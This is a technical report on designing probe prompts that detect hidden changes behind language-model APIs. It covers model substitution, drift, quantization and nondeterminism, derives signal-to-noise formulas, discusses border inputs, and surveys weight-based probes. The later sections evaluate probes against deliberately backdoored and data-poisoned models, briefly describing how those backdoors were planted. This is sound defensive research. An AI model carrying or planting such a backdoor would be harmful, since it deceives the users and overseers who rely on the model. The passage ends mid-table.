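# Choosing test prompts that reveal when a language model has changed

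## What a probe suite has to detect

Many people and companies use large language models through an API, which takes in text over the internet and returns the model's answer. The provider runs the model on its own machines, so users see the model's name, price and answers, but not its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it outputs. A provider can therefore replace or alter a model without changing its name, and users have to work out from the answers whether this has happened.

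People can detect changes in a language model by sending it test prompts and comparing the answers with earlier ones. A *probe* is a prompt sent only to check whether the model has changed. A *probe suite* is a set of probes with their stored baseline answers and a rule for raising an alarm. An *endpoint* is an address where one provider serves one named model.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score, the *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

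$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that users can often choose. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next token. Lowering the temperature makes the token with the highest logit more likely. If there are only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and over 99.99% at 0.1. At temperature 0 the formula is undefined, so the software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding.

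Testers differ in how much of a model they can see. With *black-box* access, they see only the output text. *Grey-box* access adds log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities at temperature 1, and *white-box* access includes the weights. Most outside testers have to work from text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log-probabilities on request, and then only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

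### Why an unchanged model changes its answers

The same prompt often gives different answers even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of addition can change the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, and a change in batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. Server load can therefore alter the last digits of the logits. When the top two logits are almost equal, this can swap their order, so the model picks a different token and continues from a different text.

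In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After he replaced the arithmetic routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

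Running a prompt in a batch can change the answer, but the effect is intermittent, so a few repeats may miss it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt alone and in four different batches. The answer changed from token 58 on in the batch of 8, but did not change in any of the larger batches.

Number formats and hardware can also change a model's outputs. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran small open-weight models in two common 16-bit formats on identical hardware. Depending on the model and the task, 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs. In one set of 100 arithmetic problems, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001 where the outputs diverged, versus 5.9 in comparable cases where they agreed.

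This report calls an unchanged model's disagreement with its own earlier answers *self-noise*, and the amount differs between services. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, estimated the temperature at which a stable local model would vary as much as a commercial service does at a nominal 0. Their estimates were 0.075 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, whose answers never varied. These are pilot figures from short answers, with only 30 prompts for three of the four services, and the GPT-4.1 nano estimate was 0.05 or 0.10 depending on the local model.

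### What can change behind an endpoint

The most straightforward change is *substitution*, in which the provider serves a different model from the one advertised. Doing this for only a fraction of requests is *mixed routing*. A provider may also put a new version behind an old name, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Quantization stores the weights in fewer bits to save money. A new system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's text, can alter behaviour without changing the weights. Grok, xAI's model, had three incidents of this kind on the social network X in 2025; as Chauvin and colleagues recount, xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Finally, the provider may change the infrastructure, which includes the serving software, compilers, hardware, and the system that assigns requests to servers. *Drift* is any change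 over time in the behaviour of an endpoint whose name stays the same.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the best-documented infrastructure case. On 5 August 2025, a fault began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long prompts, an upcoming feature. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

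Two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in answers to English questions. The other, in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, sometimes dropped the top token. It occurred only at certain batch sizes, and the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

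Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from normal feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public status log, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September. The company's own evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often reaches a good final answer despite an isolated mistake.

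If each request had independently run a 0.8% risk of misrouting, an outside tester sending 100 probes would have had a 55% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. At a 16% risk, 18 probes would have given a 96% chance. On Amazon's platform, where misrouting peaked at 0.18%, the tester would have needed about 385 probes for a 50% chance. To detect the problem, the tester would also have needed a probe whose answer came out differently on the wrong server. These estimates are optimistic because they assume independent requests, while Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server.

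Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, documents a second case. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. On 26 March it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. On 16 April it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of evaluations later included one that fell by 3%, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. None of the three changes affected the API. A probe suite can detect changes only along the route its prompts take, so one that used the API would correctly have shown no change while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

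### Baseline, comparison, decision

Nearly all methods follow the same procedure. The tester chooses probes, sends each one several times to record a baseline, sends them again later, measures how far the new answers are from the old ones, and decides whether the distance is too large to be due to chance. The baseline can come from the endpoint's own past or from a *reference endpoint*, which the tester trusts to serve the advertised model. A baseline from the endpoint's own past can reveal only drift, because if the provider was already serving a substitute on the first day, the substitute's answers become the baseline.

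*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system of this type. In each round, the system sends 800 short requests drawn from a fixed set of prompts. It converts the answers into vectors and computes the distance between the new set and the baseline. To judge that distance, it pools the old and new answers, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split yields a distance at least as large. In trials on a self-hosted model, the system detected a change of model family, version, serving software or quantization in the next round. It took 18 rounds, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

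Suppose a long baseline shows that a model answers a probe with token A half the time and token B the other half. The provider then changes the model, and A's share rises to 90%. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in token probability, ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester sends the probe ten times and raises an alarm if either token appears at least nine times.

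- An unchanged model would set off this rule 2.1% of the time. Each such event is a *false alarm*.
- The changed model would set it off 74% of the time. This is the *power* of the test.
- If A appears eight times, the *p-value* is 11%: an unchanged model would give a result at least that lopsided in 11% of trials. Testers commonly ask for less than 5%.

Lowering the threshold from nine to eight raises the power to 93%, but also raises the false alarm rate to 11%. *ROC AUC* scores a detector over all such thresholds. It is the probability that a changed model gets a more suspicious result than an unchanged one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The detector in this example scores 0.96.

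At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a tester who ran this check every hour would get about 188 false alarms a year, so Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence over successive rounds before they declare a change.

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of five open-weight models, each altered in 58 ways by known amounts, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning. On this benchmark, their detector, which reads the log-probabilities of one output token, scored an ROC AUC of 0.915. A test based on accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and one that compared the text of 50-token answers scored 0.670.

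### Three aims, and one difficulty

People run probes for different reasons, and a good probe for one purpose can be a poor one for another.

To detect any change at all, a user needs *canary prompts*, whose outputs shift whether or not the change matters to that user. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied or nearly tied as the most likely first token of the output.

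Identifying the model behind an endpoint requires prompts whose answers differ between models but stay consistent within each model, along with stored answers from every candidate. A very sensitive canary prompt is probably a poor choice for this, because each minor update would make its stored answers useless.

Users who want to protect a behaviour they depend on need *regression prompts*, chosen because a changed answer would break something. How the answers are scored matters as much as the prompts. When Du and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-3B, a set of programming problems in both number formats, the two texts matched on only 26% of problems, but the programs passed or failed alike on 97.6%. A suite that compared exact text would therefore have flagged about three quarters of the problems, even though the results rarely changed. Outcomes changed more often on mathematical word problems,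 where the same switch of format changed whether the answer was correct for 19% of prompts.

Every probe should respond to a change in the model but not to harmless variation, and softmax makes it hard to achieve both. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran identical prompts 50 times while varying the other requests running alongside them, and recorded the token probabilities. Rounding changed the logits by similar amounts throughout, but the probabilities moved noticeably only when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1. With two possible tokens, for example, raising one logit by 0.1 lifts a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%. A logit shift has the same effect whether it comes from new weights or from rounding, so the prompts that magnify a real change also magnify the noise.

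Repeating a prompt can help distinguish rounding noise from a changed model. Rounding noise tends to scatter around a steady average, as Chauvin and colleagues observed when they sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, whereas a changed model can move the average. But repeats cost money, and they do not help when a harmless cause has a lasting effect. For example, a provider that moves a model to different hardware may shift the averages permanently without changing the weights. Chauvin and colleagues count every such shift as a change, whatever its source, but it would be a false alarm for a user who only needs the generated code to keep passing its tests.

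## Why some prompts react more than others

Almost any change to a model's weights shifts the logits on almost every prompt. A black-box tester has to infer that shift from how often each token appears. A few dozen samples can reveal a small change on some prompts, while even 100,000 may not be enough on others. In their paper on border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues explain this difference for probes that ask for a single token.

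### The best possible test

Suppose a tester sends one prompt $n$ times and records the first token of each answer. If the draws are independent and $n$ is large, each token's share of the answers follows a bell curve around its true probability, and the curve narrows as $n$ grows. A small change to the model's weights moves the centre of the curve, and the tester has to detect that shift.

The statisticians Neyman and Pearson showed in 1933 which test does this best. When the tester knows both distributions, no test with the same false-alarm rate has more power than one that compares how probable the observed counts are under each. Chauvin and colleagues applied this result to language models. For small changes, they found, the power of the best test depends on the number of draws, the false-alarm rate and one further number, a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

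$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{n}\cdot \text{SNR} - z_\alpha\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 if the tester accepts 5% false alarms. Halving the SNR means that the tester needs four times as many draws for the same power. For a language model, the ratio is

$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^T J^T \Sigma(p)\, J\, h$$

The vector $h$ lists the change to each weight. The Jacobian of the logits, $J$, has a row for each token and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that token's logit changes with that weight. The product $Jh$ lists the shift in each token's logit. The covariance matrix of the sampled token, $\Sigma(p)$, depends only on the token probabilities $p$, and $\tau$ is the temperature.

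$h^T J^T \Sigma(p) J h$ is the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its probability. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero and softmax gives the same probabilities. A large shift in the logit of a token the model almost never outputs adds almost nothing to the variance. The SNR is high only when the change shifts the logits of likely tokens by different amounts.

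A tester who has the weights can compute $J$ and search for prompts where the shifts are large. An API user cannot compute $J$ or $h$, but can choose the prompt and often the temperature, which together determine $p$.

### Two tokens

The formula is much simpler when only two tokens have a non-negligible probability. Let their probabilities be $p$ and $1-p$, and let $g$ be the gap between their logits, so that $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/\tau})$. A change to the model shifts the gap by a small amount $\delta$.

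The signal is the resulting move in $p$. The slope of $p$ against the gap is $p(1-p)/\tau$, so $p$ moves by about $p(1-p)\delta/\tau$. The noise is the randomness of a single draw, which has variance $p(1-p)$. Squaring the signal and dividing by the variance gives

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\left[p(1-p)\,\delta/\tau\right]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{\tau^2}$$

The product $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the tokens are tied, and it falls towards zero as either token becomes certain.

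Take a shift of $\delta = 0.1$, and suppose that the tester knows the baseline exactly, accepts 5% false alarms and wants 80% power. Then $\sqrt{n}\cdot\text{SNR}$ must equal 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.49, so the tester needs $n \approx 6.18/\text{SNR}^2$ draws. For a tie at temperature 1, SNR² is 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025, and the test takes about 2,500 draws. At temperature 0.1, SNR² is 100 times as large, and 25 draws are enough. The same arithmetic gives the number of draws for other gaps:

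| Logit gap before the change | τ = 1 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact tie) | 2,500 | 220 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 230 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | 420 | 930 |
| 1 | 3,100 | 1,700 | 136,000 |

The choice of prompt hardly matters over this range at temperature 1, but it matters a great deal at 0.1, where a token one logit behind the top token appears only about once in 22,000 draws. Lowering the temperature therefore helps only if the prompt's top two tokens are close enough to a tie. For any gap between their logits, the formula gives a best temperature of about 0.42 times the gap. With a gap of 1, the test needs about 1,400 draws at that temperature.

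All these figures are first-order approximations, which treat the curve of $p$ against the gap as a straight line over the shift. For the tie at temperature 0.1, the straight line gives a new probability of 75%, whereas softmax gives 73%, so the tester needs about 27 draws. The error is larger in the bottom right corner of the table, where the test takes roughly 70,000 draws if the change narrows the gap and more than 200,000 if it widens the gap. The figure of 136,000 is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude.

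The example also assumes that the tester knows which way the gap will move. Otherwise, the tester needs about 31 draws instead of 25 for the tie at temperature 0.1. If the tester also has to estimate the baseline, with the same number of draws before and after the change, each round needs about twice as many draws.

### As the temperature approaches zero

Chauvin and colleagues proved that this split becomes absolute as the temperature goes to zero. Let $k$ be the number of tokens that share the highest logit.

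- If $k = 1$, SNR² goes to zero, so small changes become undetectable.
- If $k \geq 2$, SNR² grows without limit, provided that the change does not move all the tied logits by the same amount.

As the temperature $\tau$ falls toward zero, prompts with a single top token and prompts with a tie behave in opposite ways, which has been called a phase transition. When a single top token leads the runner-up by a gap $\Delta$, the chance of drawing any other token shrinks like $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$. That is faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, so the product of the two goes to zero. When tokens tie for the top, the draw stays evenly split among them however low the temperature goes. The variance of their logit shifts therefore settles at a fixed value, and dividing it by $\tau^2$ gives a ratio that grows without limit. In the running example, lowering the temperature from 0.1 to 0.05 cuts the nominal number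 of draws required from 25 to 6 for the tied prompt, but raises it from 136,000 to about 750 million for the prompt with a gap of 1.

The theorem's condition on $h$ is $h^T J^T \Sigma_M J h \neq 0$, where $\Sigma_M$ is the covariance for a uniform draw among the tied tokens. Chauvin and colleagues showed that this holds for almost every direction of change. A model's last layer has a separate row of weights for each token, so changes to that layer can move each logit independently. A random change to the weights therefore has zero probability of moving all the tied logits by exactly the same amount.

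The proof covers "almost every" update direction, but real updates are not random. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices, for example, often leaves the last layer unchanged, and the proof does not cover that special case. The earlier layers can still separate the tied logits, and the experiments with border inputs did detect this kind of fine-tuning. An update that moves both tokens' logits by nearly the same amount is a more practical worry. The theorem still applies, but $\delta$ is so small that the tester would need an impractically low temperature. A tie makes a probe sensitive to $\delta$ but does not make $\delta$ large, which is a reason to use several border inputs.

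### Why exact ties occur

If logits were real numbers, the probability of an exact tie between two of them would be zero. But Chauvin and colleagues saw many apparent ties, which they attribute to the limited precision of computer arithmetic and to variation between runs of the same prompt.

*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) measured the first effect in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, run in bfloat16. This 16-bit format keeps eight significant binary digits, so numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, and two logits that would differ by 0.03 in exact arithmetic often round to the same value. The top two logits were exactly equal at 1.5% of the 18,689 token positions examined. The smallest gap above zero was 0.125, and the median gap was 3.12.

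Khan and R also ran the model in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round differently, such as processing a prompt alone or in a batch of four. Of the 296 places where an answer first departed from the reference, 39% were exact ties, and none had a gap above 0.375. Du and colleagues similarly compared two number formats on a different small model and found an exact tie at the point of departure in 30 of 59 cases.

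Under greedy decoding, the software breaks exact ties between tokens by a fixed rule, so identical arithmetic always gives the same token. When Khan and R repeated their reference run on 60 prompts, all 60 answers stayed the same. On a commercial service, however, changes in server load can alter the arithmetic and change which of the tied tokens is chosen.

The theorem, by contrast, assumes a random draw at a very low temperature. When the temperature is set to 0, the closest equivalent is the background temperature that Messina and Scotta estimated from the variation that remains. If their estimate of 0.075 for GPT-4.1 nano acted like a true temperature, the tie in the running example would need about 14 draws. On a service with a background temperature of 0, a tied prompt would return the same token every time, and the tester would have to set a low temperature above 0 to see both tied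 tokens. Chauvin and colleagues report that many endpoints behave differently at temperature 0 than their behaviour just above 0 would suggest, and they suspect that these endpoints treat 0 as a special case.

Rounding also limits how far the theorem's result for "arbitrarily small" changes applies. If logits are rounded to the nearest 0.125, a shift of 0.1 in one logit either disappears or becomes a full step of 0.125, depending on the logit's original value. A small enough update can leave all of a prompt's rounded logits unchanged, and then no number of samples from that prompt will reveal the update.

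### A wide spread is not a tie

People often describe a good test prompt as "high-entropy", meaning that the next token is hard to predict. The term covers two quite different kinds of prompt.

One kind of prompt that reacts strongly to a model change has many plausible answers at an ordinary temperature. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes probes that ask the model to choose from a list of letters, numbers or colours, and compares the distribution of answers with that of a reference endpoint. The other kind, the border input, has two tokens nearly tied for first place and is useful because the temperature is low. Its entropy may be no more than one bit, the same as a coin toss.

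Suppose a prompt has ten possible output tokens, and one is a logit ahead of the other nine, which are tied. At temperature 1, the top token has a probability of 23% and the entropy is 3.2 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3. At temperature 0.1, the top token has a probability of 99.96%, and the prompt is nearly useless for detecting small changes. A prompt with only two possible tokens, equally likely, has an entropy of one bit at both temperatures, but each sample is 100 times as informative about such changes at the lower temperature.

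Adding more possible answers helps much less. If a change shifts every token's logit independently and by similar random amounts, the average SNR² is proportional to $(1 - \sum_i p_i^2)/\tau^2$. At temperature 1, this formula gives 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.9 for ten equally likely answers and 0.99 for a hundred, so going from two answers to a hundred at most doubles the information per draw. Real logit shifts are probably not independent, since related words may well move together, but this would need to have a very large effect to close the gap between a factor of 2 and a factor of 100.

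The gap between the top two logits also identified fragile positions better than entropy did in a test by Khan and R. Of the 5,253 positions they tested, 71 had a different top token when rounding changed. A small gap picked out those 71 with an ROC AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.922 for high entropy. The test covered one small model and rounding differences, not changed weights, but a weight change also flips the top token by moving one logit past another.

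Prompts that produce a wide spread of answers are still useful because they work at ordinary temperatures, so a tester can use them when a provider does not allow low temperatures. The distribution of answers can also help identify which model is responding. On a hard question, a model may give similar probabilities to a right answer and a wrong one, but it may also give a high probability to a wrong one.

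### Large changes

The theorem covers changes so small that a straight line approximates their effect. For larger changes, Du and colleagues give an exact condition. Let $v_1$ be the top token, $z(v)$ the logit of token $v$ before the change, and $\Delta z(v)$ the amount by which that logit moves. The top token loses its place if and only if some rival $v$ satisfies

$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v)$$

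A lower-ranked token replaces the top token only if it gains more than the gap between them. With a gap of 1 and a temperature near zero, a shift of 0.1 doesn't change the output, but a shift of 1.5 replaces the answer completely, which a single query can reveal.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) gives a real example of shifts too small to change the text. It compares the log-probabilities that different serving programs compute for the same model. These differed even where the programs produced identical tokens. A black-box tester would have seen no change there, while a grey-box tester could have measured the shift directly.

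Substituting one model for another is usually a large change, and prompts may rank differently for large changes than for small ones. Suppose the original model splits evenly between A and B on a border input, while the substitute always answers A. The tester needs six draws before a run of identical answers would have less than a 5% chance of coming from the original model. On a prompt where the original always answers A and the substitute always answers B, one draw is enough. The local theory gives no way to find such prompts, because it describes only small changes and these prompts depend on how a very different model behaves.

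A change can also make the prompt that detected it less sensitive to later changes. If an update moves a tied pair apart by 0.5, a tester working at temperature 0.1 will notice at once. But once the gap is 0.5, detecting a further shift of 0.1 takes about 930 draws instead of 25. Leshin and colleagues raise this as a drawback of border inputs, because the tester may have to search for new ones after each change, whereas their own fixed set of prompts can keep being used.

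### Draws that are not independent

The formula treats each draw as independent, but requests sent together may reach the same server under the same load. If the results of 25 draws have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as seven independent draws. A tester who ignores this will set the alarm threshold too low and get more false alarms than expected. Spreading the requests over time should reduce the problem, but it also delays detection.

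The formula also doesn't distinguish new weights from a harmless change of number format. Du and colleagues estimate that switching between two 16-bit formats typically shifts the gap between two logits by about 0.037 in TinyLlama, a small open-weight model. If the two logits are tied, a tester would need about 180 draws to detect a lasting shift of that size at temperature 0.1, and about 18,000 at temperature 1.

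### Long answers

The theory covers only the first token, but a change has more places to appear in a longer answer. At the rate Khan and R measured, an answer of 125 tokens contains about two exact ties. They also tested a shortcut in which the software guesses several tokens ahead and checks them together, which would not change the output in exact arithmetic. By token 64, 32% of 150 answers had diverged from the reference, and by token 128, 60% had.

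The type of question also mattered. The shortcut changed 41% of the answers to mathematical word problems, 81% of the answers to easier science questions, and 73% of the answers to harder ones. Gaps of 0.25 or less were about twice as common in the science answers as in the math answers, which fits the theory. The match is only rough, though, because the harder science questions had slightly more small gaps than the easier ones but fewer changed answers. With only 43 easier and 34 harder questions, that reversal may be due to chance.

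Models that write out long chains of reasoning seem especially sensitive to small numerical differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that their two most likely next tokens often have almost the same probability. In Du and colleagues' experiments, reasoning models gave identical text in both number formats 10 to 15 percentage points less often than ordinary chat models of the same size.

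Temperature matters for longer texts too. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for identifying the serving software, the attention routine and the type of graphics chip from a model's answers. At temperature 0, the method was right every time on all three models tested. At temperatures from 0.3 to 0.9, average accuracy was between 46% and 80%, depending on the component and the temperature. This broadly agrees with the formula, since random sampling hides small shifts. However, for one model, accuracy on two of the three components was higher at 0.9 than at 0.6.

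In principle, a whole answer always contains at least as much information as its first token, because the information in a sequence is the sum of what each token adds, given the tokens before it. To use all of it, a tester would need to know the probability of every continuation before and after the change, which is impossible from text alone. Practical tests compare texts more crudely and can lose most of the advantage of a longer answer, which may help explain the weak score of 50-token answers on the TinyChange benchmark. Longer answers also cost more, and once two texts have diverged, later differences may only be consequences of the first. Chauvin and colleagues leave the extension to several tokens for future work, so there is no equivalent formula yet for choosing answer length.

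## Probes computed from the model's weights

Testers who have a model's weights can compute its most sensitive inputs directly. To evaluate these probes, researchers compute them on a model they own, record its answers, fine-tune or compress a copy, and count how often the copy answers differently.

### Sensitive samples for image classifiers

The method began with image classifiers. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, considered a customer who uploads a neural network to a cloud service and later wants to check that the service is still running the same network. The customer keeps the original and can send images to the hosted copy.

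Let $f(W,x)$ be the network's outputs for an image $x$, given weights $W$. The gradient $\partial f/\partial W$ plays the same role here as the Jacobian $J$ did for logits. The customer does not know in advance how the weights will change, so the search looks for the image with the largest gradient overall:

$$v = \arg\max_x \left\|\frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - v_0\| \le \epsilon$$

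The squared norm is the sum of the squares of the gradient's entries. The search starts from an ordinary image $v_0$ and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise this sum. The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the result looking like an ordinary image, so that the provider cannot recognise the test. A large gradient means that random changes to the model alter the output a lot on average, but a particular change may still barely affect it.

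A single image cannot reveal changes to every weight, because if a neuron outputs zero for that image, small changes to the weights on its outgoing connections don't affect the answer. Zecheng He and colleagues therefore generated a pool of candidate images and repeatedly selected the one that activated the most neurons not activated by earlier selections.

They then altered networks in several ways. A trojan made a face-recognition network misidentify people only when a trigger was present. Two other changes made a traffic-sign network misclassify stop signs while still classifying other signs correctly. A fourth change stored an image classifier's weights in 8 bits instead of 32. The table shows how often the altered network gave at least one probe image a different top label than the original network did.

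| Planted change | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in face recognition | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign misread as any other sign | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stop sign misread as a speed limit | 97.9% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights stored in 8 bits | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Two ordinary images detected the first stop-sign attack only 10.6% of the time. When the service returned its top three labels instead of one, a single computed image detected all four changes every time.

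He and colleagues had no false alarms because they treated the classifiers as deterministic, always giving the same image the same label. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so later researchers had to redesign the test. The original method also could not distinguish tampering from a legitimate update, and the customer had to compute new probes after every update.

### From large gradients to decision boundaries

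When a service returns only the top label, a probe with a large gradient can still miss a change, because the top class may lead by too much for the shift to alter the label. Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, therefore placed their probes where the boundaries between several classes meet. They chose a few classes and adjusted an image to maximise the entropy of the probabilities over those classes, which brings the probabilities close to equal.

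Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *SDBF*. Their method looks for places near a boundary where the outputs also change steeply, then spreads the probes along the boundary so that they do not all test the same part of it. They report that it was more sensitive than earlier label-only methods and used less compute. SDBF aims for both a large logit shift and a small gap, which a good probe needs according to the signal-to-noise ratio derived earlier.

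### ESF: the longest internal vector

*ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adapts gradient-based probes to language models. Maximising the full gradient is slow because it requires computing the gradient of a gradient, so *ESF* replaces the full gradient with a quantity that is much easier to compute.

A language model's last layer multiplies a vector $a$, the output of the layer before it, by a weight matrix to get the logits. Each logit is the dot product of one row of weights with $a$, so its gradient with respect to that row is $a$. With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, the gradient of all the logits with respect to the matrix therefore has norm $\sqrt{d}\,\|a\|$. Since $d$ is fixed, the most sensitive prompt for this layer is the one whose $a$ has the largest norm.

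The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from 2,500 randomly selected inputs and adjust each one by gradient ascent to lengthen $a$.
2. Keep the 500 inputs with the longest vectors.
3. For each, record the 50 tokens that the original model is most likely to output first.
4. To build a suite, pick one probe at random, then keep adding the probe whose $a$ lies farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen.
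5. Send each probe once, and raise an alarm if any answer begins with a token outside its recorded set.

The argument for looking only at the last layer is weaker than the calculation for that layer. Bai and colleagues prove that the sensitivities of different layers rise and fall together within constant factors, but their bounds can widen exponentially with the number of layers in between. Their direct comparison is more informative than this proof. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with a backdoor trained into its last three layers, a single probe computed from the full gradient caught 62.2% of changes, while a single ESF probe caught 47.6%. With five probes, the rates were 100% and 99.6%. A single full-gradient probe took 84 seconds to compute, compared with 24 seconds for an ESF probe.

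In the same setting, two probes chosen to be far apart caught 88.2% of changes, compared with 61.6% for two chosen at random. Two probes that each catch 47.6% of changes would together catch 72.5% if they failed independently, so the probes in a random pair tend to miss the same changes, while each probe in a spaced pair tends to catch what the other misses.

### RESF: the gradient of the entropy

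Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, started from the output probabilities instead. They wanted prompts with a large Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's first-token distribution and the changed model's. This is the average, over tokens drawn from the original, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For a small weight change $\Delta$,

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^T F(x)\,\Delta$$

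where $F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the token probabilities respond to the weights. This is half the squared signal-to-noise ratio for the same change. Computing $F$ for a whole language model is too expensive, so Hu and colleagues used the gradient of the output's entropy $H$ as a first-order stand-in. They argue that its squared norm, divided by the square of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, is a lower bound on the sum of $F$'s diagonal entries. The search then maximises

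$$\left\|\nabla_\theta H(x)\right\|_2 - \lambda H(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The second term penalises prompts whose answers are unpredictable, since these would cause false alarms. In tests on a fully fine-tuned, poisoned Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single probe caught 89.4% of changes with both terms, 64.3% without the penalty and 42.9% with the penalty alone.

The search starts with 20 random tokens. It adjusts their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, for 500 steps, treating them as continuous numbers. It then spends another 200 steps swapping in real tokens that preserve the sensitivity.

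The tester records the original model's token probabilities at temperature 0.7, then sends each probe up to 100 times and applies two rules. The first raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list appears too early. For example, if such tokens have a combined probability of 0.1% and the tester accepts 1% false alarms, an appearance in the first 11 answers counts as too early. The second rule starts at the 30th answer and compares the observed counts with the recorded probabilities. It first fits a temperature to the counts, so a provider that only lowers the temperature should not trigger an alarm.

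The entropy gradient is zero at an exact tie. With two possible tokens at temperature 1 and a logit gap of $g$, the entropy changes with the gap at a rate of $-g\,p(1-p)$. This rate is largest in size at a gap of about 1.54, where the top token has a probability of 82%, and the penalty pushes the search towards even more predictable answers. At temperature 1 this is only a modest drawback, since a gap of 1.54 needs about 1.7 times as many draws as a tie. At low temperatures such a prompt can barely detect small changes. Hu and colleagues found that detection fell at low temperatures, to about 85% with five probes at temperature 0.1. RESF therefore suits services that sample at ordinary temperatures, and would tend to miss the border inputs that work best near temperature zero.

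### What the planted changes showed

Both papers used the same five open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights: two from Qwen2.5, two from Llama 3 and one from Mistral. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,000 instruction examples, either all clean or with 10% poisoned to plant a backdoor. In each run, they updated all the weights, only the last three layers, or small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA). They also quantized each model to 8 and 4 bits. The one-probe columns below give the range of detection rates across the five models, and the five-probe columns give the lowest rate.

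| Planted change | ESF, 1 probe | ESF, 5 probes | RESF, 1 probe | RESF, 5 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
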